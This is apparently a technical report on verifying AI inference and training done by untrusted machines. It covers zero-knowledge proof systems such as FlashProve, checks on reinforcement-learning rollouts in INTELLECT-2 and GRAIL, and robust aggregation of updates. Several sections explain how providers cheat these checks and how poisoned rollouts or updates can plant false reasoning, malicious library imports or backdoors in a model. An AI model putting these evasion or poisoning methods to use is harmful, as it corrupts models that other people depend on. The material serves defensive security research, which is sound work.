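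In practice, the provider gets its "random" numbers by hashing everything it has written so far, instead of exchanging messages round by round. If it changes a false claim to suit the numbers, the numbers change too. According to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), one request in Anthropic's system involves about 2,000 sum-checks.

### Softmax and rounding

Sum-check handles only addition and multiplication. Language models also use softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Proof systems replace the exponential with a lookup table.

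Suppose a model gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1. The table lists e^(−d), in thousandths, for every distance d below the top score, in steps of a quarter. The top score has a distance of 0 and an entry of 1,000, and the other has a distance of 1 and an entry of 368. Dividing each entry by their total, 1,368, gives probabilities of 731 and 269 thousandths. The checker can test the first division by multiplying 731 by 1,368. The result is 1,000,008, which matches 1,000 × 1,000 within rounding.

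The provider must also prove that each pair it used, such as (4, 368), is really in the table. zkLLM, a 2024 system by Haochen Sun and colleagues, does this for all lookups at once. It condenses each pair to a single number and checks the equation

Σ 1/(α + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α + tⱼ)

at a random α, where the sᵢ are the pairs the provider used, the tⱼ are the rows of the table, and mⱼ is how many times the provider claims to have used row j. A made-up pair adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match, except by extraordinary luck.

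Floating-point arithmetic is harder to prove. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and proving that single addition means proving that the provider worked out which number is larger, shifted the digits and rounded correctly. Most systems avoid this by converting the model to integers, which also removes the rounding differences between honest machines. The provider still has to round between layers to keep the numbers from growing, but the proof can use lookup tables to check that too.

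The proof then covers the integer version of the model, whose answers can differ from those of the original.

### How FlashProve works

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect when a routing service secretly substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker alters the answers. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters.

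The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, and each buyer downloads 6.5 MB to use it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

After that, the provider answers requests as usual and makes the proofs later, on separate hardware that recalculates each answer from a record of the request. Buyers get replies without waiting for the proofs, but they may act on a false reply before its proof is due.

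Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only some of its parameters, about 17 billion. In its mixture-of-experts layers, a router sends each token to one of 128 experts, and every token also uses one shared expert. FlashProve has to prove only the calculations that used the active parameters. It also proves that the router picked the right expert, without revealing which one.

The weights take up 232 GB, far more than the 80 GB on an H100, so the prover keeps them in main memory and loads a piece at a time. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists the requirements as one H100, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of main memory. Few owners of gaming PCs could make these proofs themselves.

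Generating one proof takes about 58 seconds, and generating a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds. Each proof is 18.78 MB, about 2,300 times the size of a TOPLOC fingerprint for an answer of similar length. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

### Which tokens a proof covers

Most of the tokens counted in the headline speed of about 110 tokens a second are not part of an answer. The figure comes from dividing 24 windows of 1,024 tokens, one per request, by the test's 223 seconds. Drawing on the technical report, 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that each proof in the main test checked only one output token, the first one after the prompt.

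The team also ran a test that checked every reply token, and found no measurable increase in proving time. Counting only reply tokens, the speed was 39.1 tokens a second, or about 363 per window. This figure is more useful for a buyer who wants proof of a whole answer.

The window also limits context, so the prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. That is ample for a customer review but too little for a long contract.

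The main test proves that the output token was the model's highest-scoring choice. Most chatbots pick tokens partly at random, so even an honest provider's answers would often fail this check. A shared random seed, as in Token-DiFR, could in principle solve this, because the proof could then include the noise added to each score.

Rounding can also cause an honest provider's proof to fail. The team started from public 4-bit weights and converted them to an integer model. If the provider serves buyers with ordinary floating-point software, that software will occasionally pick a different token than the integer model would when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If this happens with one token in 1,000, about 30% of 363-token answers would contain at least one token that the provider can't prove. The safest course is to serve the integer model, so that the answer and the proof come from the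 same arithmetic.

### What the team verified formally

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The guarantees are that honest proofs pass, that false ones fail except with negligible probability, and that proofs don't leak the weights. By 杨's count, Lean files make up about 95% of the published code.

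Two programs can check FlashProve's proofs. Lean guarantees that one of them accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. That program is slow, so buyers would normally use a faster one written in C++. Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof, but the tests can't rule out a malicious proof that exploits a bug in the C++ version. A buyer with a lot at stake could run both.

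Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they mean what the paper claims.

The team did not formally verify the program that makes the proofs. A bug in that program shouldn't let a provider fool a buyer, because a sound checker rejects bad proofs. But it could make an honest provider's proofs fail or leak information about the weights. A leak matters more to the owner of a secret model than to somebody renting GPUs to run an open one.

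The whole system also depends on nobody being able to break BLAKE2, the hash function it uses. That assumption seems safe, and quantum computers are not expected to break hash-based proofs.

### What a proof costs

At 110 tokens a second, proving a million tokens takes 2.5 hours on one H100 and costs about $5 if the H100 rents for $2 an hour. That rate counts every token in the window, including the prompt. Counting only reply tokens, the rate is 39.1 a second, so proving a million takes 7.1 hours and costs about $14.

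孙 reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same requests normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. At the 72-fold ratio, a $5 proof covers work that normally costs about 7 cents. But these ratios compare proving with prefill, in which the model reads tokens, and reading is faster than generating text. Karvonen and colleagues found that generating a reply token takes three to five times as much GPU time as reading it. If that holds here, proving a window with 363 reply tokens takes about 30–42 times as much GPU time as answering the request did.

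Proving every job would cost too much for a market in cheap inference, but the market could ask for proofs only on jobs it picks at random after the provider has committed to its answers. Lin and Zhang's formula gives an audit rate of 1 in 6,300 for a provider with 2,000 jobs a day. At that rate, a 72-fold cost would add about 1% to the GPU bill. No auditor could be bribed to approve a wrong answer, and rounding would cause no false accusations if the provider served the integer model.

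A home provider could presumably pay somebody with an H100 to make the proofs. The buyer wouldn't have to trust the H100's owner, since a false proof would fail verification no matter who made it. But the owner could refuse to finish the job, and a missing proof wouldn't show who was at fault, so the market would need a second prover before penalizing anybody.

For an open model, rerunning a job is usually cheaper than proving it. A checker with a GPU can check about 72 answers for the price of proving one. Proofs make more sense when the weights are secret, when the buyer has no GPU to check with, or when so many people want to check the same answer that their reruns would together cost more than a single proof.

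Nobody offers FlashProve as a service. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab, and that Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress".

### Earlier systems and rivals

Speeds have improved a great deal since 2024.

| System | Largest model | Hardware | Time to make a proof | Proof size |
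|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | A100 | under 15 minutes | under 200 KB |
| VerInf | 400 billion parameters | DGX Spark | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 93.6 GB |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion parameters | H100 | 58 seconds alone, 9.3 seconds each in a batch of 24 | 18.78 MB |

zkLLM was the first of these to prove a full pass through a model with billions of parameters. Its proofs are much smaller than FlashProve's because it uses commitments based on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break.

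VerInf is an earlier open-source system that also proved Llama 4 Maverick. 杨 reports that FlashProve is 5,500 times faster than previous methods, which is about the ratio between the two systems' times in the table. That figure overstates the progress in the method, because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer, while FlashProve ran on an H100, a much faster data-centre card, and worked on 24 requests at once. VerInf's proof is also about 5,000 times larger, a difference that doesn't depend on the hardware, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores.

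DeepProve, from the company Lagrange, aims to prove every token of an answer, while much earlier work covered only a single pass through the model. Its developers describe it in a 2026 paper as the first efficient system to do so. Like zkLLM, it uses lookup tables for softmax, and it rounds each operation's results back to small integers.

The startup Attestable announced a competing system in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the system accepts 16,000 tokens of context, about 16 times FlashProve's limit, and also needs integer matrix multiplications. Attestable calls its results alpha. It has not published its code, so outsiders can't check those results, though they can check FlashProve's.

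Some researchers expect the computational overhead of proofs to keep falling. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois discussed how several groups had narrowed the gap between proving and ordinary inference over two years. The workshop's summary calls real-time proofs for frontier models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". To reach that point, FlashProve would need to become about 70 times faster or use 70 extra GPUs for each one that serves customers.

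Recursion, in which one proof shows that other proofs are valid, may also reduce proof size. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses this method. The buyer then has less to download and check, but the provider has more to compute.

### Checking a random sample of the calculation

A provider can avoid most of the work of making a proof by committing to all of a job's intermediate results and proving only a few of them. In a 2026 proposal from Offchain Labs, a blockchain company, and the City University of New York, the provider puts these results in a Merkle tree. The checker picks random paths from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals the numbers along them. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are somewhat larger.

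Each path crosses every layer, so a provider who invents an entire layer should fail on the first path. If only 1% of the numbers in a layer are wrong and the checker picks among them evenly, one path has a 1% chance of finding an error and 300 paths have a 95% chance. If only one number in a layer of 4,096 is altered, 300 paths would miss it 93% of the time.

The scheme therefore relies on different models producing different internal values nearly everywhere. The team found the necessary patterns in ResNet-18, a small image model, and Llama-2-7B. This is reasonable evidence that the scheme catches a provider who swaps in another model to save money, but much weaker evidence that it catches a saboteur who runs the right model and changes as little as possible.

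The proposal is meant partly for providers who lose money when caught, and by the earlier formula, that penalty lowers the audit rate needed to deter cheating. If a check detects only 10% of cheats and a provider stands to lose the equivalent of 14,000 job payments, auditing one job in 1,400 is enough, even if cheating saves the full price of each job. Each proof takes a few milliseconds, so a market could audit far more often than that.

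TensorCommitments, the alternative to TOPLOC mentioned earlier, commits to values from inside the model as well as the last layer's activations. The buyer can't be certain about the values that aren't revealed, so a small change to one of them can go unnoticed.

In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), researchers at Ritual start instead with methods that let a provider run a model without seeing the prompt. The buyer adds a few tokens for which it can recognize the right model's output. The provider can't tell these tokens from the rest, so it can't run the right model on them alone.

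Ritual reports that this approach is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method, but the comparison dates from February 2026, nine months before FlashProve. The approach also gives a weaker guarantee, because the hidden tokens can reveal that a provider ran a different model but don't prove that every step of the answer was correct.

Secure multiparty computation could keep the data private by splitting it among several machines so that none can read it alone. However, a Sybil attacker who owned all of those machines could recombine the pieces and identify the test tokens. Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one machine because it computes on encrypted data, but it is very slow for large models.

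### Proving a training run

Training is harder to prove than inference because each step also calculates a gradient and updates the weights, and a run has many thousands of steps. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. The models that strangers have trained together are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

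A 2026 proposal describes how to prove the training of a frontier model. The system is still only a design, intended mainly for verifying international agreements on AI. The developer would commit to a training plan before the run starts. During the run, the machines would add their intermediate results to Merkle trees, and observers would record the traffic between machines to compare it with those commitments. The developer would then use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove the execution of an ordinary program, to show that the calculations followed the plan.

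The virtual machine would have built-in support for bfloat16 and 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the proof could cover the arithmetic that the GPUs performed. The developer wouldn't have to train an integer version of the model. According to the proposal, such proofs look impractical today because of how researchers have built them, not because of any fundamental limit. That may be right, but someone would have to build a working prototype to measure how much overhead the floating-point support adds.

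Even FlashProve's 72-fold overhead would be too much for a full training run. Proving a 40-day run like Agora's on the same machines would take 2,880 days, or almost eight years. Proving a random 1% of the steps would take 29 days but would miss a single corrupted step 99% of the time.

The design also fits a data centre better than a permissionless network. Observers could install equipment between a known company's racks, but when the machines are in hundreds of homes, the traffic passes through routers that the providers control.

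## Accepting reinforcement-learning samples from unknown machines

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores these attempts, called rollouts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Proving that a whole training run was done correctly is impractical, but most of the work is generating rollouts, which is ordinary inference, so the checks for inference apply to it. An organizer can therefore accept rollouts from unknown machines and let only trusted machines change the model's weights.

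This arrangement suits home computers because providers don't have to communicate with each other and they send back kilobytes of text, whereas the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 128 GB. The providers' copy of the model can also be slightly out of date. *INTELLECT-2* reports that a small model trained on rollouts from weights up to four updates old improved as fast as one trained on fresh rollouts.

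The systems in this section use a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, say 16, and each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of a correct answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely. If all 16 scores are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

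### How INTELLECT-2 checked rollouts

INTELLECT-2 is a 32-billion-parameter model for mathematics and programming that the company Prime Intellect released in May 2025. The company started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and improved it with rollouts from outside contributors' GPUs. Each round went like this:

1. The trainer sent out new weights through relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average for 62 GB. Each provider hashed its copy and compared the result with the trainer's hash. This protected honest providers, who could otherwise be penalized for using a corrupted download.
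2. The provider computed a seed from its address, the round number and the number of files it had already submitted. The seed determined which problems it had to attempt.
3. The provider generated rollouts, added TOPLOC fingerprints, scored the answers and uploaded everything in a file.
4. Trusted validators checked a random part of what the providers had submitted.
5. Accepted files went to the trainer. A provider whose file failed lost money and its place in the pool.

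| What the validator checked | Cheat it was meant to stop |
|---|---|
| The fingerprints match the current weights | Running a smaller, compressed or outdated model |
| The answer reaches the maximum length, or the model gave its end marker a probability above 10% | Cutting answers short to save work |
| The chosen tokens' probabilities have no second cluster near zero | Writing the answer with a small model, then running the real one over the finished text |
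| The problems match the seed | Choosing easy problems or reusing old ones |
| Scores and advantages lie within set limits | Reporting absurd values |
| The file has the right format | Crashing the trainer |

The rule about endings is crude. If the model gives its end marker a probability of 5% at some point, an honest provider will stop there one time in 20, and the validator will reject the answer. A cheat can stop wherever the probability is 11% and still pass the check.

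The check on scores leaves a bigger gap. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* launch post confirms that providers computed the scores themselves, and the published checks don't include rescoring the answers. A provider could apparently mark a wrong answer as correct by giving it a score of 1, which is within the limits. For mathematics, trusted machines could close this gap with little compute, because scoring mostly means comparing the answer with a known solution.

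The checks also don't stop a provider from choosing which of its own answers to submit. The seed fixes the problems, but a provider can generate 100 answers to one of them and submit any 16. If it submits only correct answers, the advantages are all zero and the trainer discards the group. But it could submit its longest correct answers along with a few wrong ones, and these would pass every check because they are all genuine. Generating the extra answers takes more computation, so this would appeal more to a saboteur than to a provider trying to save electricity.

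Making the fingerprints slowed providers by about 1%. Validators usually finished within a minute, while collecting a full batch of rollouts took 22 to 29 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how many files were rejected, so we can't tell how often providers cheated or how many cheats the checks caught. The finished model scored 78.8 on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, slightly above QwQ-32B's 76.6, so nobody ruined the training. However, a hidden backdoor wouldn't affect that score.

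Anyone could contribute to the run, and four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough, but it was small and fairly centralized. The report's acknowledgments name 18 contributors, at least two of whom appear to be its own authors. A central server invited each machine, and the trainer, validators and relays were all trusted.

### When several machines share one model

For SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect collected four million model answers as training data. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs joined in three days. Joining required no permission, but 736 of them (59%) were H100s and H200s in eight-GPU servers, which few people have at home.

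One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, is too large for a single GPU, so the network ran it on groups of machines. Each machine in a group ran some of the layers and passed its activations to the next. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes how a new version of TOPLOC checks such a group.

Suppose machines A, B, C and D each run a quarter of the layers, in that order. The validator first checks D's output. If it is right, the validator accepts the work of all four, because an error in an earlier stage would normally have carried through to D's output. If it is wrong, the validator replays the stages in order and compares each result with that machine's fingerprint. If A's matches but B's doesn't, B is the first faulty machine and loses its reward. C and D may have cheated too, but they received wrong numbers from B, so their outputs would be wrong even if they were honest. To judge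 them, the validator would have to repeat their work on the inputs they actually received.

Group rewards can be unfair to honest machines. The network rejects the whole answer when one machine spoils its part, so if it pays only for accepted answers, the machines that did their parts correctly get nothing. In a group of eight machines that each independently spoil 1% of answers, about 7.7% of the group's answers fail. A machine can also share in a reward it didn't earn by keeping its tampering within the tolerance for rounding error.

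The new version also lets validators check how the tokens were chosen, using reproducible randomness much as Karvonen and colleagues do in Token-DiFR.

Prime Intellect reports that checking typically took 25 times less compute than generating the answers, and that the false-positive rate was 0.000925%, or 37 penalties in four million samples. The company counts every penalty as a mistake, which suggests that it didn't identify any real cheats. It also assumes that validators checked every sample. If they checked only 1%, the rate would be about 0.09%, still low enough for the penalties discussed earlier. But a low false-positive rate doesn't show that the system catches cheats, and the company gives no detection rate.

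### GRAIL

GRAIL is a similar system on Bittensor, where providers earn cryptocurrency for rollouts. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes its first version. Public randomness determines which problems providers get, and validators rescore the sampled answers, which closes the gap in INTELLECT-2.

GRAIL's fingerprint takes four bytes per token, half as much as TOPLOC's. The provider takes the 32 largest activations, sorts them into coarse size classes, multiplies each class number by a random coefficient and adds the results. The validator repeats this at 16 positions and allows a small difference at each. Templar Research puts the chance of guessing all 16 totals at one in 2^148, assuming all totals are equally likely. But sums of random terms cluster around zero, so somebody who always guessed zero would pass at more than 1% of positions, and the chance of passing all 16 is closer to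 one in 2^100. That is still negligible, but a real cheat would use something like a compressed copy of the model instead of guessing. Such a copy gives nearly the right activations, and Templar Research reports no detection rate for it.

The account of the early deployment describes how providers actually cheated, which the INTELLECT-2 report does not. Some wrote answers with a smaller model and used the right one only to make the fingerprints. Others changed the first few tokens to include the solution, so the model hardly had to reason and the answers became much shorter.

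GRAIL's developers responded by checking the probability the correct model assigns to each submitted token. The main measure is the 10th percentile of these probabilities. Validators calculate it for the whole answer to catch a substitute model, and separately for the opening to catch inserted solutions. Honest answers sometimes fail this check, so GRAIL bans a provider only if a large share of its sampled rollouts fail. A failed fingerprint leads to an immediate ban of about two hours.

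In this first version, the trainer used each batch of rollouts while validators were still checking it, so bad rollouts could influence training for one six-minute window. Templar Research says this didn't destabilize learning, but bad rollouts can introduce a backdoor without destabilizing learning, and banning the provider doesn't undo the update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a later version whose trainer uses verified rollouts, so the developers may have fixed this.

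The later version also sends only the weights that have changed. About 99% of the weights stay the same after each update, because most changes are too small to register at 16-bit precision. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the average download from 14 GB to 108 MB. At 100 megabits a second, the download takes nine seconds instead of 19 minutes.

GRAIL discourages Sybil attacks by making pay proportional to the fourth power of a provider's share of the rollouts. A provider that splits its work evenly between two identities earns an eighth as much as it would with one (2 × (1/2)^4). But the rule hurts small providers. One A100 with the standard software made about 128 rollouts per window, while the top provider made more than 7,000, or about 55 times as many. The top provider would therefore earn about nine million times as much, so the owner of one GPU has almost no financial reason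 to join.

GRAIL's original team may no longer run it. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the founder of Covenant AI, the company behind GRAIL, announced a departure from Bittensor in April 2026, though the team's networks survived.

### Correct answers with poisoned reasoning

GRPO usually scores only an answer's format and final result, then applies that one score to every token. If a rollout contains the false statement "2 + 2 = 5" but ends with the right answer, training makes the false statement more likely along with the rest. A program can likewise pass all its tests while importing a code library that an attacker controls. The attacker can keep the library harmless until developers deploy the trained model.

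*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested such attacks on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Four participants, one of them malicious, shared their answers and trained on the combined set. The table shows what the honest participants' models learned within 100 training steps, and whether two defences stopped it.

| Attack | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
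| Irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | Nearly 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| "2 + 2 = 5" | About 90% of relevant answers | Failed | Worked only after about 50 steps |
| Importing the attacker's library | Over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer. Hiding the correct solutions from participants didn't help, because the attacker could generate several answers and assume the most common one was right.

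The effect of a smaller malicious share depended on how the participants divided the work. When each participant contributed a few answers to every problem, inserting a phrase stopped working at very low shares. When each participant wrote all the answers to its own problems, the false equation spread almost as well at lower shares as at 25%. With this second division, the attacker could make half the answers to a problem correct but poisoned and the other half wrong, which gives the poisoned answers the greatest combined influence. According to the project's code page, one-covenant's *grail*, GRAIL uses this riskier division, with providers generating 16 rollouts per problem.

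The token check rejects an answer if any of its tokens is outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. A strange phrase fails, but a wrong answer may pass, because "5" is probably among the top 50 choices after "2 + 2 =". One attacker generated 80 answers to each problem with the model and submitted the longest correct one. These long answers pass the check because they are the model's own output.

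The judge is a separate 14-billion-parameter model that checks answers for mistakes and irrelevant material. It accepted 1.5% of the answers with false equations and 3.8% of those with the inserted phrase, but it rejected about a quarter of good human-written solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of the good solutions, but also 37% of the answers with the inserted phrase. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, so these results probably overstate the judges' reliability.

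INTELLECT-2's and GRAIL's probability checks would probably miss a single false equation. They are designed to detect answers written by a different model, and one unlikely token among a thousand barely changes the 10th percentile of token probabilities. The fingerprints would still match, since they don't show who wrote the text.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, making the arithmetic exactly reproducible and using a known random seed for each answer. Validators could then reject any answer that differed by even one token from what the model would produce with that seed. If the network also chose the seeds and required an answer for each, a provider couldn't generate 80 answers and pick the longest.

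That would not help if the problems were poisoned. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that 200 poisoned training samples were enough to plant a backdoor that weakens a model's safety training, with almost no effect on its training performance. A network that accepts problems from strangers would have to check the problems too.

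## Accepting training updates from unknown machines

An organizer that buys rollouts can keep control of the model's weights. It can't do this in pretraining, where a model learns from billions or trillions of tokens of text. Nearly all of the work there is computing gradients, so unknown contributors have to submit changes to the weights.

In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every worker holds a full copy of the model, trains it on different text and sends an update. The organizer averages the updates and applies the result to every copy. To save bandwidth, workers often train alone for multiple steps, then send the total change, called a pseudo-gradient.

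### What one worker can do to an average

Suppose ten workers each send an update for a single weight. Nine honest workers send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, which add up to 9. The tenth wants the average to be −5, so it sends −59, and (9 − 59)/10 = −5. To make the average of *n* updates equal *v*, an attacker sends

*nv* − (the sum of the other updates).

The same calculation works for every weight at once, so one worker can replace the whole update with one of its choice. It doesn't have to see what the others sent, because if its estimate of their sum is off by 1, the average misses the target by only 0.1.

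The coordinate-wise median is the simplest defence. For each weight, the organizer sorts the ten values and averages the middle two. Here those are 0.9 and 1.0, so the result is 0.95.

Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, picks one worker's entire update. If at most *f* of the *n* workers are dishonest, each update *xᵢ* gets the score

*s*(*i*) = Σ ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖²,

where the sum covers the *n* − *f* − 2 other updates closest to *xᵢ*. The lowest score wins. With *f* = 1, the score of −59 is about 25,000, while 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.44, so Krum uses one of those three. It wastes the other workers' computation, although a variant averages several of the best updates.

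Centred clipping, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), starts from the previous round's result *v* and limits how far any worker can pull away from it:

new *v* = *v* + (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *v*) × min(1, τ/‖*xᵢ* − *v*‖).

If *v* is 1 and the limit τ is 0.5, the −59 counts as 0.5, and the result is again 0.95.

| Rule | Dishonest workers it tolerates | Main assumption |
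|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half | Honest values for each weight lie close together |
| Krum | Fewer than (*n* − 2)/2, or 3 in 10 | Honest updates differ little compared with the size of the gradient |
| Centred clipping | 10% in the original proof | Honest updates are similar, and τ suits their spread |

When three of ten workers are dishonest, Krum's proof requires the true gradient to be about nine times as large as the typical error in one honest worker's estimate. In language-model training, the error is often larger than the gradient, so the proof's guarantee often doesn't apply, though Krum may still work in practice.

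All three limits also count identities, not people. A Sybil attacker who registers enough workers can exceed any of them.

### Small distortions that add up

These rules stop a worker that sends −59, but not one that sends 0.8 every time. Honest updates differ because the workers train on different text, and in 2019 Baruch and colleagues showed that attackers can hide within this variation. If honest values for a weight typically differ from the mean by one unit, an attacker can shift every weight by half a unit in a harmful direction and still be closer to the mean than most honest workers, so Krum may even select its update.

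Honest errors mostly cancel over time, while the attacker's shifts accumulate. Suppose honest noise moves a weight up or down by about 1 at each step, and the attacker adds a steady 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the noise has moved the weight by about 100 and the attacker has moved it by 1,000.

Momentum makes an attacker easier to spot. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, for example nine-tenths of its previous average plus one-tenth of the new gradient. This reduces the noise to about 23% of its original size but leaves a steady shift unchanged, so an attacker has to make its distortion more than four times smaller to stay as well hidden. *Learning from History* combined momentum with centred clipping, which consistently beat the other defences in its tests.

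*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2021) added random checks. A public random seed determines the data for each worker's gradient, so another worker can recompute that gradient. After each step, randomly chosen workers recompute the gradients of a few others, and the network bans anyone whose gradient was wrong.

Clipping complements random checks because it limits the damage from one step, so an attacker needs many steps and risks a check on each. If the network checks each worker on 2% of its steps, an attacker escapes detection for 100 steps 13% of the time and for 500 steps 0.004% of the time. The checks add about 2% to the computation. However, unless honest gradients are exactly reproducible, the checks need a tolerance, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping its changes within it.

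A banned attacker can return under a new name, so a probation period would help. Agora has something similar for technical reasons. According to Avraham and colleagues, a newcomer usually spends 500 training steps catching up before its weights are included in the average.

### Paying for what an update achieves

Gauntlet judges an update by its effect, not by how the worker made it. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe using it on Bittensor to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Workers can use more data or better settings than the standard program, and they earn more if that improves their updates. Checking updates by exact recomputation would rule this out.

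The validator measures the model's loss *L* on some text, applies a small multiple β of one worker's update Δ to the weights θ, and measures the loss again:

score = *L*(θ) − *L*(θ − βΔ).

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A harmful update gets a negative score.

Scores vary widely between rounds even when a worker does the same thing, but the ranking of workers within a round is more stable. The validator therefore compares five randomly chosen workers each round and updates their ratings, much like chess ratings.

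Paying for results gives workers a reason to copy. They upload their updates to storage that everyone can read, so a worker can skip the training and submit a copy of another worker's update as its own. It can also register twice and upload the same update under both names.

To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns different text to each worker in each round. The validator tests each worker's update on its assigned text and on random text, scoring +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps less, and keeps a running average of these scores. If an honest worker's update helps more on its assigned text in 80% of tests, its average settles around 0.6. A worker who copies an update or ignores the assigned text should score +1 only about half the time, so its average should be near zero. Since Gauntlet multiplies the worker's rating by this average, such a worker earns almost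 nothing.

A more careful cheater could copy a good update and add a little training on its own assigned text. A cheater with two identities could also train once on the text assigned to both and submit the same update under each, since the update should fit both sets better than random text. Gauntlet squares scores when it calculates pay. This is a milder version of GRAIL's rule against splitting work, but it doesn't discourage duplicates that each keep a high score. Lidin and colleagues don't report testing either method of cheating.

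Checks that need less compute cover more workers. An update must arrive within a short time window and have the right format. Each worker also sends two values from every block of its weights, which the validator uses to estimate how far the worker's copy has drifted. A worker that fails any check, for example by being more than three updates out of step, loses a quarter of its running average.

Lidin and colleagues concede that a worker could still send one destructive update before its rating falls. To limit the damage, they scale all updates to the same overall size, average them, and use only the sign of each averaged value, so every weight moves up or down by a fixed amount. They say this greatly reduced the effect of bad workers but give no figures.

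Updates of equal size can still have unequal influence on individual weights. An honest update of size 1 spread over a million weights changes each by about 0.001. An attacker that concentrates its update on 100 weights can change each by 0.1, which exceeds the combined change from 14 honest workers. In principle, it could decide which way those weights move in every round until its rating drops.

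The finished model did about as well as one trained conventionally. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. In the team's simulations, ratings rose for workers that processed more data and fell for workers that were out of sync. The team didn't simulate a deliberate attacker.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest test of Gauntlet so far. Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and at least 70 participants contributed. Each was expected to have at least eight B200s, so they were not hobbyists. In each round, participants trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold.

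Gauntlet ranked the participants and used at most 20 updates per round. The organizers also rescaled each update relative to the median size so that no single update could dominate.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
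| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

The two comparison models were trained in ordinary data centres. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU comes from a short final phase on higher-quality data, which raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. The lead is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the strangers' updates in the main run, though bad updates clearly didn't ruin the training. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

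The paper reports much less about cheating. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the organizers used 16.9. The cap of 20 would have excluded at least 4.4 of the other 7.5 anyway. The paper mentions failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying as reasons for rejection, but doesn't report how often each occurred. Templar Research's progress report, *checkpoint one*, notes few spikes in the loss, which is some evidence against crude sabotage but not against subtle tampering.

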